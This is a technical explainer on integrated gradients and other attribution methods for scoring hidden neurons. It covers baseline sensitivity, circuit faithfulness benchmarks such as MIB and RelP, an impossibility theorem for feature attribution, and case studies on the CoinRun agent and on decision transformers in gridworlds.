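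More draws of noise may not improve the scores much. Goh and colleagues compared one noise baseline with the average over five on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Their perturbation test scores, where lower is better, hardly changed (21.51 to 21.54 for one classifier and 21.05 to 20.99 for the other), but the heatmaps became smoother.

### The Distill study

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which Sturmfels and colleagues published in the online journal Distill in 2020, compares these choices in detail. It attributes the outputs of Inception V4, an image classifier with over 80% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, to the input pixels. It shows heatmaps for four pictures and uses 500 samples per heatmap. Besides a constant colour, it covers five kinds of baseline:

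- The maximum-distance baseline is the valid image farthest from the actual one, so every pixel moves. It avoids the blind spot for the baseline colour, but it contains a lot of information about the original picture and so doesn't represent absence.
- A blurred copy of the picture removes detail in a way that looks natural. It favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
- Uniform noise gives each pixel a random valid value.
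- Gaussian noise is centred on the actual picture. As the noise gets stronger, this baseline approaches uniform noise, because the values have to stay within the valid range.
- Training images stand for the values a pixel might have had if nobody knew it.

The choice of baseline visibly changed the heatmaps. Black pixels get zero attribution under a black baseline, and any other constant colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. A single noise image has it at scattered pixels that happen to match the picture, and averaging over several noise images removes these gaps.

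The study also connects Gaussian baselines to SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps from several noisy copies of the input. Expected gradients with Gaussian baselines multiplies gradients by only the noise. One version of SmoothGrad multiplies them by the whole noisy input instead, and takes gradients only at the noisy end of the path. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's heatmaps look smooth because independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can't rely on one pixel of a group.

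To compare the baselines quantitatively, they took 1,000 correctly classified pictures, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with mean or blurred values, and measured how fast the logit of the correct class fell. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as those two when the test replaced pixels with blurred values. In another test, which replaced a box around each heatmap's centre of mass, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random heatmaps, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle of the picture.

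Sturmfels and colleagues don't name a best baseline, because they found problems with every way of judging one:

- Looking at heatmaps can mislead. They altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner gave away the answer, and the network relied on that corner. An edge detector, which ignores the network altogether, produced more convincing pictures than expected gradients, which correctly highlighted the corner.
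- Replacing pixels creates images unlike any in training, so the logit may fall because the image is strange and not because the pixels were important. Interpolated images are just as unfamiliar.
- Retraining the network on the altered images addresses this, but it is expensive. It can also fail when two features are correlated, because the retrained network may switch to the feature that the original ignored.
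- A sound method should give different heatmaps for trained and untrained networks. But on another altered set of digits, where scattered noise encoded the answer, expected gradients gave similar heatmaps for an accurate network and a random one.
- They gave every baseline 500 samples, although baselines from a distribution need more samples than constant ones to satisfy completeness.

The result for the blurred baseline suggests that a replacement test favours baselines that resemble its replacement values. This is certain for hidden neurons with a linear policy head, because replacing neuron i with its mean lowers the logit difference by wᵢ(hᵢ − mean), which is exactly the neuron's score from the mean baseline. The mean baseline will therefore perform best on any such test that replaces neurons with their means, as will the zero baseline when the test replaces them with zero.

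### Recent tests on hidden neurons

Most tests of baseline sensitivity still concern input pixels. An exception is *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, which scored 16,384 routes from one neuron in the first hidden layer of a digit classifier to the logit for the digit 3. The scores are a finer version of conductance, since the contributions of all the routes through a neuron add up to its conductance. The paper compared scores from black, grey, white and average-image baselines on the same pictures of 3s that it used to check the number of steps.

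The ranking was fairly stable across baselines. The sets of top 10, 100 and 1,000 routes under the black baseline generally overlapped by more than 0.8 with those under each of the other baselines. These figures exclude pictures on which the neuron stayed inactive along the whole path, which were nearly half of the total. With the grey baseline, for example, 541 of the 1,012 pictures remained.

Signs were stable on most pictures too, but on a few, nearly all the routes changed sign together. On those pictures, the neuron's activation lay between its values on the two baselines, so it rose along the path from one baseline and fell along the path from the other. This reversed the contribution of every route through the neuron. Similarly, with a linear policy head, any neuron's score changes sign exactly when its activation lies between its two baseline values.

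When the paper averaged the contributions over all the pictures first, none of the top 1,000 routes changed sign. Contributions can therefore change sign on individual observations even when their average does not.

The paper also tested a model of the mouse retina with 36 output cells. Replacing the average frame of a film with a uniform grey of the same average brightness left the ranking of 256 routes almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.96. This is a mild test because the two baselines are very similar. However, the total size of the positive and negative contributions rose from a median of 6.2 times the net output with the average frame to 8.2 times with grey.

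These results are encouraging for someone choosing among blank baselines, but they are weaker evidence about contrasts between real observations. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* considers it reasonable to expect agreement only between baselines that represent the absence of input. Both tests also concern routes to a single output, so they don't show how much the ranking of an agent's neurons by logit difference would change with the baseline.

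### A procedure for checking sensitivity

The following check uses only the joint layer path and recorded play, and it takes little compute because most passes go through the policy head alone.

1. Choose the baselines before looking at any scores, and write down the question that each one answers. A reasonable set is zero (if the neurons do switch off in play), a sample of recorded frames, and two or three counterfactual observations. Record the logit difference at every baseline.
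2. Compute the attributions for each observation and each baseline, with enough steps for the individual scores to settle. For the sample of recorded frames, repeat the calculation with a fresh sample. If the two runs disagree with each other, a disagreement with another baseline means nothing yet.
3. Compare the rankings for each pair of baselines by counting how many of the top k neurons they share. Many neurons usually have scores near zero, and their order is mostly noise, which can distort a correlation over the whole layer. Report the overlap expected by chance as well. For the top 10 of 128 neurons it is about 8%, but for the top 64 it is 50%.
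4. Count the sign changes among neurons whose scores are well above the numerical error, and do this for each observation before averaging. For each neuron that changes sign, check whether its activation lies between the two baseline values.
5. Sort the claims. If zero and the recorded frames both serve to answer a general question, such as which neurons the agent relies on here, a claim should hold under both. If two counterfactuals give different rankings, each claim can stand, but it has to name its contrast.

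In the jump and wait example, the speed neuron mattered more than the enemy neuron with a baseline of (0, 0) or (0, 1), the two tied with (1, 0), and the enemy neuron mattered more with (2, 0). The analyst should therefore drop the claim that the speed neuron mattered more. The analyst can still say that the speed neuron accounts for the agent jumping at this enemy instead of waiting, as it would if it were standing still, because that claim includes the comparison it depends on.

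## Whether the scores predict the effect of interventions

Integrated gradients guarantees only one prediction about interventions, which follows from completeness: returning the whole layer to its baseline lowers the logit difference by the sum of the scores. Smaller interventions can have very different effects even when the scores are identical, so a neuron's high attribution does not guarantee that silencing it would make the agent less inclined to jump.

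In this example, three policy heads have two neurons each, with both activations at 1 and a baseline of zero. On the joint layer path, every neuron gets an attribution of 1/2.

| Logit difference | Fall when one neuron goes to 0 | Fall when both go to 0 | Rise when one neuron goes up by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a₁ + a₂)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| a₁a₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| min(a₁ + a₂, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

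The scores match the effect of removing one neuron only in the first row, where the neurons don't interact. How closely real networks resemble that row has to be tested by experiment, and the result depends on whether the analyst removes one neuron, removes many, or changes one slightly.

### Removing one unit at a time

In 2018, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with ablation in an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They calculated each convolutional filter's conductance for the logit of the top label by adding up the conductance of its neurons. For each of 100 pictures, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, ablated them one at a time, and correlated the conductances with the resulting drops in the logit. They repeated this for three other methods and ran a similar test on a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews.

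| Score | Correlation with ablation, image network | Correlation with ablation, sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Conductance predicts the effect of ablation well, but gradient times activation predicts it better and takes less computation. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this as partly an artefact. Removing one filter while keeping the others is much like computing a gradient with a large step, so the test favours a score built from the gradient at that point. The three policy heads above show the same thing, since gradient times activation gives 0.5, 1 and 0, which are exactly the falls in the first column.

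Whether this counts as an artefact depends on the question. Gradient times activation is the better predictor here of what happens if a single neuron fails. That doesn't make it better at dividing the credit, since its scores add up to 2 for the second head and 0 for the third.

Internal influence has a negative correlation in the sentiment network because one of the factors it leaves out, the numerical representation of the words, has mostly negative values there.

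Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many high-conductance filters they had to silence before the image classifier's prediction changed. The average was 3.7 out of 5,484. Only three of the 100 pictures needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. Silencing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five pictures. This is good evidence that conductance finds filters that jointly affect the prediction. But they don't give the count for gradient times activation, so it isn't clear that conductance was worth the extra computation. ImageNet also has 1,000 labels, many of them similar, so a fairly small disturbance to the network may be enough to change the top one.

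In a third test, they used the scores to choose filters for a new classifier. They picked four sets of five labels, such as five kinds of boat, and ranked the filters by their scores on about 30 training pictures per label. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of only the top filters. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent over all four sets, where guessing would give 20.

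| Score used to choose the filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance does best in this test, most clearly when only a few filters can be selected. However, the test involved no intervention on the original network, so it shows only that high-conductance filters carry information about the label. A filter could carry that information even if the network made little use of the filter.

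### Keeping a few neurons and removing the rest

Researchers who study language models usually test many units at once. They call a small set of units that is supposed to produce a behaviour a circuit, and they test it by ablating everything else. The standard measure is faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that survives:

Faithfulness = (D(circuit) − D(nothing)) / (D(full network) − D(nothing))

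D(circuit) is the average logit difference when only the circuit's units keep their activations, and D(nothing) is the average when every unit is ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. The opposite test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest, and a perfect circuit then leaves a share of 0. (Arora and colleagues call this second measure completeness. It has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients, so "remainder" is a clearer name.)

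An analyst needs to measure both faithfulness and the remainder. In the OR gate min(a₁ + a₂, 1), keeping only the first neuron gives a faithfulness of 1, but the remainder is also 1 because the second neuron alone produces the same output.

Neurons that receive a large share of the credit don't necessarily form a faithful circuit either. In the jump and wait example, the logit difference was h₁h₂ − h₂ with activations (2, 1), and neuron 1 got all the credit from a zero baseline. If neuron 1 keeps its activation and neuron 2 is set to zero, the logit difference and the faithfulness are both 0, because neuron 1 has an effect only in combination with neuron 2, whose score was zero.

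Arora and colleagues ran this kind of test on individual neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model is given the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and the output is the logit of the matching verb form, "are", minus the logit of "is". The counterfactual sentence changes the subject's number, here to "The parent". The researchers used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of sentences for computing the scores and 40 others for the test. They averaged each neuron's scores over the 300 pairs, kept the k neurons with the highest averages, set the rest to their mean activations, and measured faithfulness and remainder for many values of k.

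IG-activations used ten backward passes in this comparison, while a method called RelP needed only one. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and remainder, and integrated gradients needed more to do as well. Llama has about 460,000 neurons of this kind, although the same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two units here.

RelP again found better circuits than integrated gradients when Arora and colleagues dropped the matched sentences and computed the scores from the original sentences alone, with a baseline of zero. It also did better when they ablated neurons by setting them to zero instead of to their means. However, all of these tests use one grammatical task, and ten steps may be too few for integrated gradients in such a deep network.

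A second experiment used RelP scores to choose neurons for steering, which means multiplying their activations by a constant. For a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected, but steering the sixth, which seemed to represent the idea of a state, didn't change it. Across 50 such questions, steering a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. High scores were therefore useful for finding neurons to steer, but they didn't guarantee that steering would change the answer, even for a whole group of neurons.

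### How RelP works

RelP runs the network normally but simplifies it for the backward pass. Llama's activation function, for example, multiplies its input x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1. RelP holds that factor at its actual value and lets only x vary. It also treats attention weights and normalization divisors as constants. Where the network multiplies two signals together, RelP halves the gradient, because otherwise both signals would get credit for the whole product. A neuron's score is its change from the baseline times the gradient in this simplified network.

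In the jump and wait example, the halved gradient of h₁h₂ is 0.5 for neuron 1 and 1 for neuron 2, and the term −h₂ subtracts 1 from the second. With a zero baseline, the scores are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 × 0 = 0. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, but requires an integral. Arora and colleagues prove that the simplified parts of the network preserve the total credit in general when the baseline is zero. With a counterfactual baseline, the scores need not add up to the difference between the two outputs, because the constants come from only one of the two runs.

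Many agents have policy heads made only of linear maps and ReLUs, and for these RelP gives the same scores as the one-gradient approximation from *Attribution Patching*. A ReLU multiplies its input by either 0 or 1, and holding that factor constant gives the ordinary gradient. RelP therefore still gives both neurons of a saturated OR gate a score of zero. Arora and colleagues' results are a reason to try RelP on agents with attention or gating, but they provide little evidence about small ReLU policies.

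### A benchmark of larger components

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It covers four language models and tasks such as arithmetic, school science questions and identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. The methods mostly score connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, the large components that make up each layer. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual input and measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. The circuit-model distance is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, so lower is better.

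Arora and colleagues added RelP to the results for Llama 3.1. The table also gives averages worked out from the six published scores on the three smaller models, GPT-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2.

| Method | Llama 3.1, five tasks | Smaller models, six scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| One gradient | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| RelP | 0.08 | not tested |
| IG-inputs | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| IG-activations | 0.16 | 0.04 |

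All four methods are far better than chance, but their ranking depends on the model. IG-activations is the best of the three methods tested on the smaller models but the worst of the four tested on Llama. On two of the five Llama tasks, all the methods score 0.00 or 0.01, so the differences come from the three question-answering tasks. Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best attribution method on this benchmark, though on average it ties with a single ordinary gradient. Mueller and colleagues find IG-inputs best on average over all the models.

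These averages don't show which method would rank an agent's neurons best. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and a method can score the block correctly but divide the credit badly among its neurons. The models also aren't agents. The closest test on an agent is Hilton and colleagues' weight editing of their CoinRun agent.

The benchmark's second measure, the circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness, so values above 1 count as better than 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a ratio of 3.20 for IG-inputs on Gemma-2 in the task about two people. The circuits favored the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model did, because they left out components that oppose it. Similarly, keeping only the neurons that support jumping would produce an agent that is more likely to jump than the real one, so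 an explanation of the real agent has to include the neurons that oppose jumping too.

### Where the errors come from

The first source of error is interaction between neurons. When the activations of k neurons are multiplied together and the baseline is zero, each neuron's score is 1/k of the effect of ablating it. When neurons are redundant, a neuron's score is larger than the effect of ablating it alone.

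Measuring each unit's effect exactly doesn't solve this problem. Mueller and colleagues patched every connection separately and expected this to find the best circuits. They got a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, where IG-activations got 0.01. They also tested how well each method recovered the connections in a network trained to have a known circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, exact patching scored 0.28, IG-activations scored 0.81 and randomly assigned scores got 0.44. Exact patching may have done poorly partly because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. They also note that the effects of removing connections one by one may not predict the effect of removing many together.

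Noisy gradients are another source of error. In a deep network the gradient changes abruptly along the path, so a few samples may represent it poorly. Arora and colleagues used ten steps and Mueller and colleagues used five, both fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed. Numerical error, which more steps would reduce, could therefore explain some of the apparent weakness of integrated gradients in these tests.

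More steps won't help if the scores vary from one input to the next. One team described by Arad and colleagues found that some connections had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. The team recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped connections whose sign was unstable. With two other changes to how it selected connections, it matched or improved on the earlier methods in several tests. For Llama on multiple-choice questions, however, the distance was worse, at 0.45 compared with 0.09 for a single gradient. Another team averaged the scores of several methods, including both variants of integrated gradients, and got the best result for Qwen on multiple-choice questions, a distance of 0.04.

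*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that an alternative called CEAP finds circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, and at least as stable under resampling. Integrated gradients still seems more stable than a single gradient, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found ten-step scores substantially more stable on larger models.

The analyst's settings can matter even more than the sample. In an experiment with a Llama model, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) combined the IG-inputs scores of different examples by their median instead of their sum and also changed the type of patching. Only 8.6% of the connections in either the resulting circuit or the study's reference circuit were in both.

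Two circuits can both work even when many of their connections differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared three methods whose chosen connections overlapped by only 25% to 60%, but the resulting circuits showed a similar pattern when tested on other groups of inputs. So if an agent still jumps with only 50 neurons intact, those neurons are sufficient, but a different 50 might be too.

The last source of error is that the path can pass through states the network never produces, where training does little to constrain the gradients. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, includes a variant whose path adapts to the network. This variant takes about twice as much computation and can help where the straight line crosses saturated regions, but *CircuitKIT* still recommends the straight line as the default.

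Ablation can also create unfamiliar states, so if a score and an ablation disagree, the score is not necessarily wrong. Replacing activations with values from a real observation makes the intervention more realistic, but mixing activations from two observations can still create a state that neither observation would produce.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the scores can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model's output responds when one input changes slightly around its actual value. The theorem applies to hidden neurons if they are treated as inputs of the policy head. For example, the scores may fail to predict whether a slightly higher activation would make the agent more or less likely to jump.

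The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each neuron, then each neuron's score depends only on its own function. There are two further assumptions:

- The baseline lies outside the range of small changes that the question is about. A zero baseline usually does, unless the neuron is nearly off.
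- The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever the output does near the actual activation, the class must include models that combine this behaviour with any two-piece linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviour.

Suppose an analyst uses the neuron's score to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Let the specificity be the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst model that fits. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

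specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

A layer with one neuron is enough to show the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual activation 1, and consider two policy heads:

D(h) = h

D(h) = 1.5h − 2.5 × ReLU(h − 0.8)

Both logit differences are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual activation, so any complete method gives the neuron a score of 1 for both. But raising the activation slightly above 1 raises the first logit difference and lowers the second, which peaks at h = 0.8. The general proof works similarly, by fixing the function's behaviour near the actual activation and changing the function elsewhere to give the score any desired value.

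Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem occurs in very simple models. For the functions axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the slope there in at least a quarter of cases, for a range of baselines. This is one of their two replies to the objection that the problem is a worst case and that training doesn't favor networks that mislead analysts.

Second, they tested whether the scores could predict how trained networks respond to changes in a feature, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. The scores had to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. It generally did worse with a baseline of zero, which was the mean of the tabular data, than with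 a baseline of each feature's minimum. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was about as good as guessing on images, so the poor results there are not specific to complete methods.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem covers only small changes in a neuron's activation, so it doesn't apply when the neuron is returned to its baseline. In the one-neuron example, setting the activation to 0 lowers both logit differences by 1, as the score predicts. The theorem is therefore compatible with the correlations of 0.79 and 0.88 between conductance and ablation. When several neurons interact, the score alone doesn't determine the effect of ablation, as the three policy heads at the start showed, but in trained networks it is evidently informative.

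Linear policy heads are also an exception, because dividing a neuron's score by the difference between its activation and its baseline gives its weight, and the weights predict the effect of every intervention on the layer. For other policy heads, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably predicts the effect of a change if the change is small enough.

For larger changes, they recommend simply running the model at many points. Suppose the slope of the output is never steeper than L, and the analyst wants to know whether changing a neuron by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. With n random trials, a test that never raises a false alarm detects such a neuron with probability

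1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for ten features.

An analyst can test an agent's neurons directly one at a time, since each trial takes one pass through the policy head, but can't test every combination. Attribution scores help the analyst choose which combinations to try. The analyst can ablate the ten highest-scoring neurons together on observations not used to compute the scores, then compare the fall in the logit difference with the falls from ablating random sets of ten and from ablating the ten neurons ranked highest by gradient times activation.

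## What the method has shown in trained agents

The 2020 study of CoinRun by Hilton and colleagues is still the fullest use of integrated gradients inside an agent, but it mostly explains the agent's estimate of its chances of success, not its choice of action. Later studies have traced actions to larger parts of a network, applied the method to an output other than the action logit, or examined neurons with other tools. Few, if any, attribute the difference between two action logits to individual hidden neurons.

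### The CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, a character has to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level without touching enemies, buzzsaws or lava. Hilton and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the game for about two billion time steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The network has no memory and receives one 64 × 64 pixel frame at a time. It has five convolutional layers and two dense layers, followed by ten output units, one for the value and nine for the action logits.

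Two of their changes to an existing architecture also suit integrated gradients. They removed the connections that skip layers, so any layer's scores account for the whole change in the output. They also replaced max pooling with a smoother operation to make the gradients more continuous.

The study focused on layer 2b, the third convolutional layer, because interpretable features were much harder to find in the others. The layer has 32 channels, one for each detector. The attributions follow a path that moves all the layer's neurons together from zero to their actual activations. Zero was chosen as the baseline because the value there is of a typical size. The gradients come from ten points along the path, α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, which may be too few.

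CoinRun rewards the agent only for collecting the coin, so the value function estimates the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time. Hilton and colleagues therefore describe positive attributions as "good news" and negative ones as "bad news".

Layer 2b has thousands of neurons, so they grouped its channels with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers by combining a few patterns, each a weighted mix of the columns. They computed value attributions for a few thousand frames and arranged them in a table with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. Because the table can't contain negative numbers, they put the positive and negative parts of the attributions in separate rows.

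Each resulting group tended to be close to a single channel. Factorising the attributions usually picked out more relevant features than factorising the activations, because a channel can respond strongly to something that hardly affects the value. With four groups, the features were buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right.

### What the value scores looked like

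In one frame, which Hilton and colleagues say they cherry-picked, ten combinations of position and group accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. They suggest that the network recognizes objects from a few small configurations of pixels.

The signs were usually as expected, positive for coins and negative for enemies. But the buzzsaw group had a positive score at one position and a negative score right next to it in the same frame. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is collinearity, meaning that some features nearly always occur together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both work equally well in training, but the second gives the wall a negative score.

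If this guess is right, the odd signs in the attribution are correct, because the network subtracts 1% for the wall and would also do so in a frame with a wall and no coin. That would not mean the agent's chances are worse near long walls.

Scores were least orderly on unusual frames. In one, the value fell from 94% to 85% for a single time step because the network mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw. The attributions pointed mainly to the character, but most features had large positive and negative scores at once. In such cases, a significant part of the attribution often lay outside the groups. Hilton and colleagues have no good explanation for the strange scores, though they suspect more complicated interactions between features. The factorisation gives every frame equal weight, so rare frames have little influence on the groups. This matters in practice because unusual frames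 are often the ones an analyst most wants to explain.

Clear features also depended on varied training. Two researchers judged which features were interpretable in networks trained on different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. On average, they judged 20% of features interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. The researchers could partly guess which networks had trained on more levels, and Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative. Even so, an agent trained on only a few levels probably won't have such tidy groups.

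### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To test their reading of the features, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights that come after layer 2b. If v is a feature's direction among the 32 channels, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

This removes the activations' component along v before the next layer uses them. Because v is close to a single channel, the edit is nearly the same as cutting that channel's outgoing connections. Each version ran on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

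| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both edits mainly affected the intended hazard. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the extra collisions with enemies moving right. But the buzzsaw edit produced only about 39% of the increase in buzzsaw collisions that would occur if the agent couldn't detect buzzsaws at all (last row). Repeating the edit raised this to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

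The edits could change the agent's actions even though the attributions were for the value, because the value and the action logits both depend on layer 2b. The result is good evidence that the policy uses the buzzsaw channel, but it is little evidence that the size of a score predicts the size of an effect. Removing a buzzsaw detector should make an agent hit buzzsaws however the analyst found the detector, and the test includes no channels chosen by a simpler score.

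### From the value to an action

Hilton and colleagues note that the method works for any output of the network. To explain an action, an analyst would replace the value with a logit difference and keep the rest of the calculation. A channel's score for an action can differ in sign from its score for the value. A buzzsaw is dangerous, so its channel should have a negative score for the value, but the same channel may have a positive score for jumping rather than waiting. A positive value score for a coin also doesn't show that the agent heads for coins, and some CoinRun agents ignore the coin.

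The reason for choosing a zero baseline doesn't carry over either. Even if the value is typical at zero activation, the policy may not be neutral there, and checking this for nine actions involves 36 pairwise logit differences.

"Jump" isn't even a single action in CoinRun. The agent can press up, up and left, or up and right, and all three lead to a jump. An analyst who only cares whether the agent presses up can use the log-odds of the whole group:

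D = log Σ exp(Fₖ) over the three up actions − log Σ exp(Fₖ) over the other six

A term shared by all the logits cancels in D too. The gradient of D weights each action's logit gradient by that action's share of its group's probability. These shares change along the path, so the analyst has to integrate D's gradient directly rather than combine the nine logits' attributions afterwards.

Grouping the channels also takes more work, because each choice of output needs its own factorisation. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses integrated gradients to score hidden neurons, then factorises the scores into a smaller set of patterns. For each input, it attributes a single output value to the neurons, because scoring every logit separately would add a third dimension to the table and make the factorisation intractable. Its code also offers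 the sum of the largest logits and the entropy of the output as targets. For a policy, the entropy is safer, because any term shared by all the logits would affect the sum but not the entropy.

### Direct logit attribution in gridworlds

Before 2025, the closest work on action logits was an analysis of a small decision transformer. This kind of model learns from recorded play to predict the next action, given the observation and a target reward. The model's task was to cross a grid to a goal square without hitting walls or obstacles that moved.

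The model had a single layer with two attention heads and one MLP block. The researcher removed the normalization steps, so the action logits were a linear function of the sum of the embeddings, the heads' outputs and the MLP's output. Multiplying each of these by the output weights gives its direct contribution to each logit. He used the logit for moving forward minus the logit for turning right, to avoid interpreting single logits. The left and right logits were strongly correlated, so he lost little by ignoring left turns.

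He describes this as a single-step version of the method from the CoinRun study. With a zero baseline and one step at α = 1, integrated gradients reduces to gradient times activation, which is exact for a linear map like this one. However, the units are whole components rather than hidden neurons.

The same calculation works for the observation's direct effect on the logits. The model received a number for the type of object on each square and another for its colour. For the square directly in front of the agent, the weights were 0.27 for the object number and −0.742 for the colour number, which gives these contributions to moving forward over turning right:

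| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This direct route steers the agent away from walls and towards the goal, but it slightly favours walking into obstacles. Ablation showed that one attention head was responsible for avoiding them. Without that head, the agent hit obstacles even with a target reward of 0.9.

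Removing the head also weakened the MLP's push against moving forward. Direct attribution credits that push entirely to the MLP, so it understates the head's importance. Integrated gradients could include the head's indirect effect through the MLP if the analyst treated the embeddings and the heads' outputs as the layer under study and the MLP as part of the policy head. The researcher considers his analysis a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence.

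*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* studies another decision transformer, whose agent sees a key or a ball at the start and should later walk to the matching object. The output is the logit for turning left minus the logit for turning right. The researchers analyzed the observation embeddings and found a direction that separates keys from balls. To test it, they added decoys to the first frame, such as two balls when the original object was a key.

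Two decoys usually produced 80% to 90% of the effect of swapping the original object. Single decoys were less predictable, sometimes producing roughly half the effect and sometimes almost none. In one configuration, a key at one position produced 43% of the change and a key at another position only 3%.

When the researchers changed the direction itself, the logit difference behaved similarly, rising in a roughly straight line in some situations and along an S-shaped curve in others. On the flat part of an S-curve, the feature is saturated, so a single-step attribution would miss it.

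### Expected reward in place of a logit

A single action logit also leaves out what happens after the action. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for language models that solve problems in many steps. It treats the model as a policy and each token (word fragment) the model writes as an action. Its method, Integrated Policy Gradient, attributes the expected reward for the whole answer, where the reward might be 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.

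A reward like this has no gradient, because a marked answer is simply right or wrong. But its expected value does, since changing an activation changes the probability of each answer. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. This gives

∂J/∂hᵢ = average over sampled answers of Σₜ Aₜ × ∂ log π(aₜ)/∂hₜᵢ

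Here J is the expected reward, hₜᵢ is neuron i's activation when the model writes token aₜ, and Aₜ is the advantage, or how much better the answer did than expected. Subtracting an expected reward doesn't change the average gradient, because the log-probability gradients average to zero. In practice, Li and colleagues sample three or five answers per problem, subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divide by the standard deviation.

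They then interpolate the layer's activations from a baseline of zero to their actual values in ten steps. A neuron's score is its change from the baseline at each token times its average gradient along the path, summed over the tokens.

Their proof of completeness requires sampling new answers from the altered model at every point of the path, but the formula they give for the scores samples from the unaltered model. This can change the scores a lot. Suppose one neuron goes from 0 to 1 and raises the log-odds of a right answer linearly from 0 to 2. The probability of a right answer rises from 50% to 88%, so the neuron should get a score of 0.38. With answers from the unaltered model, the formula gives 0.88 × 0.12 × 2 = 0.21 (before dividing by the standard deviation).

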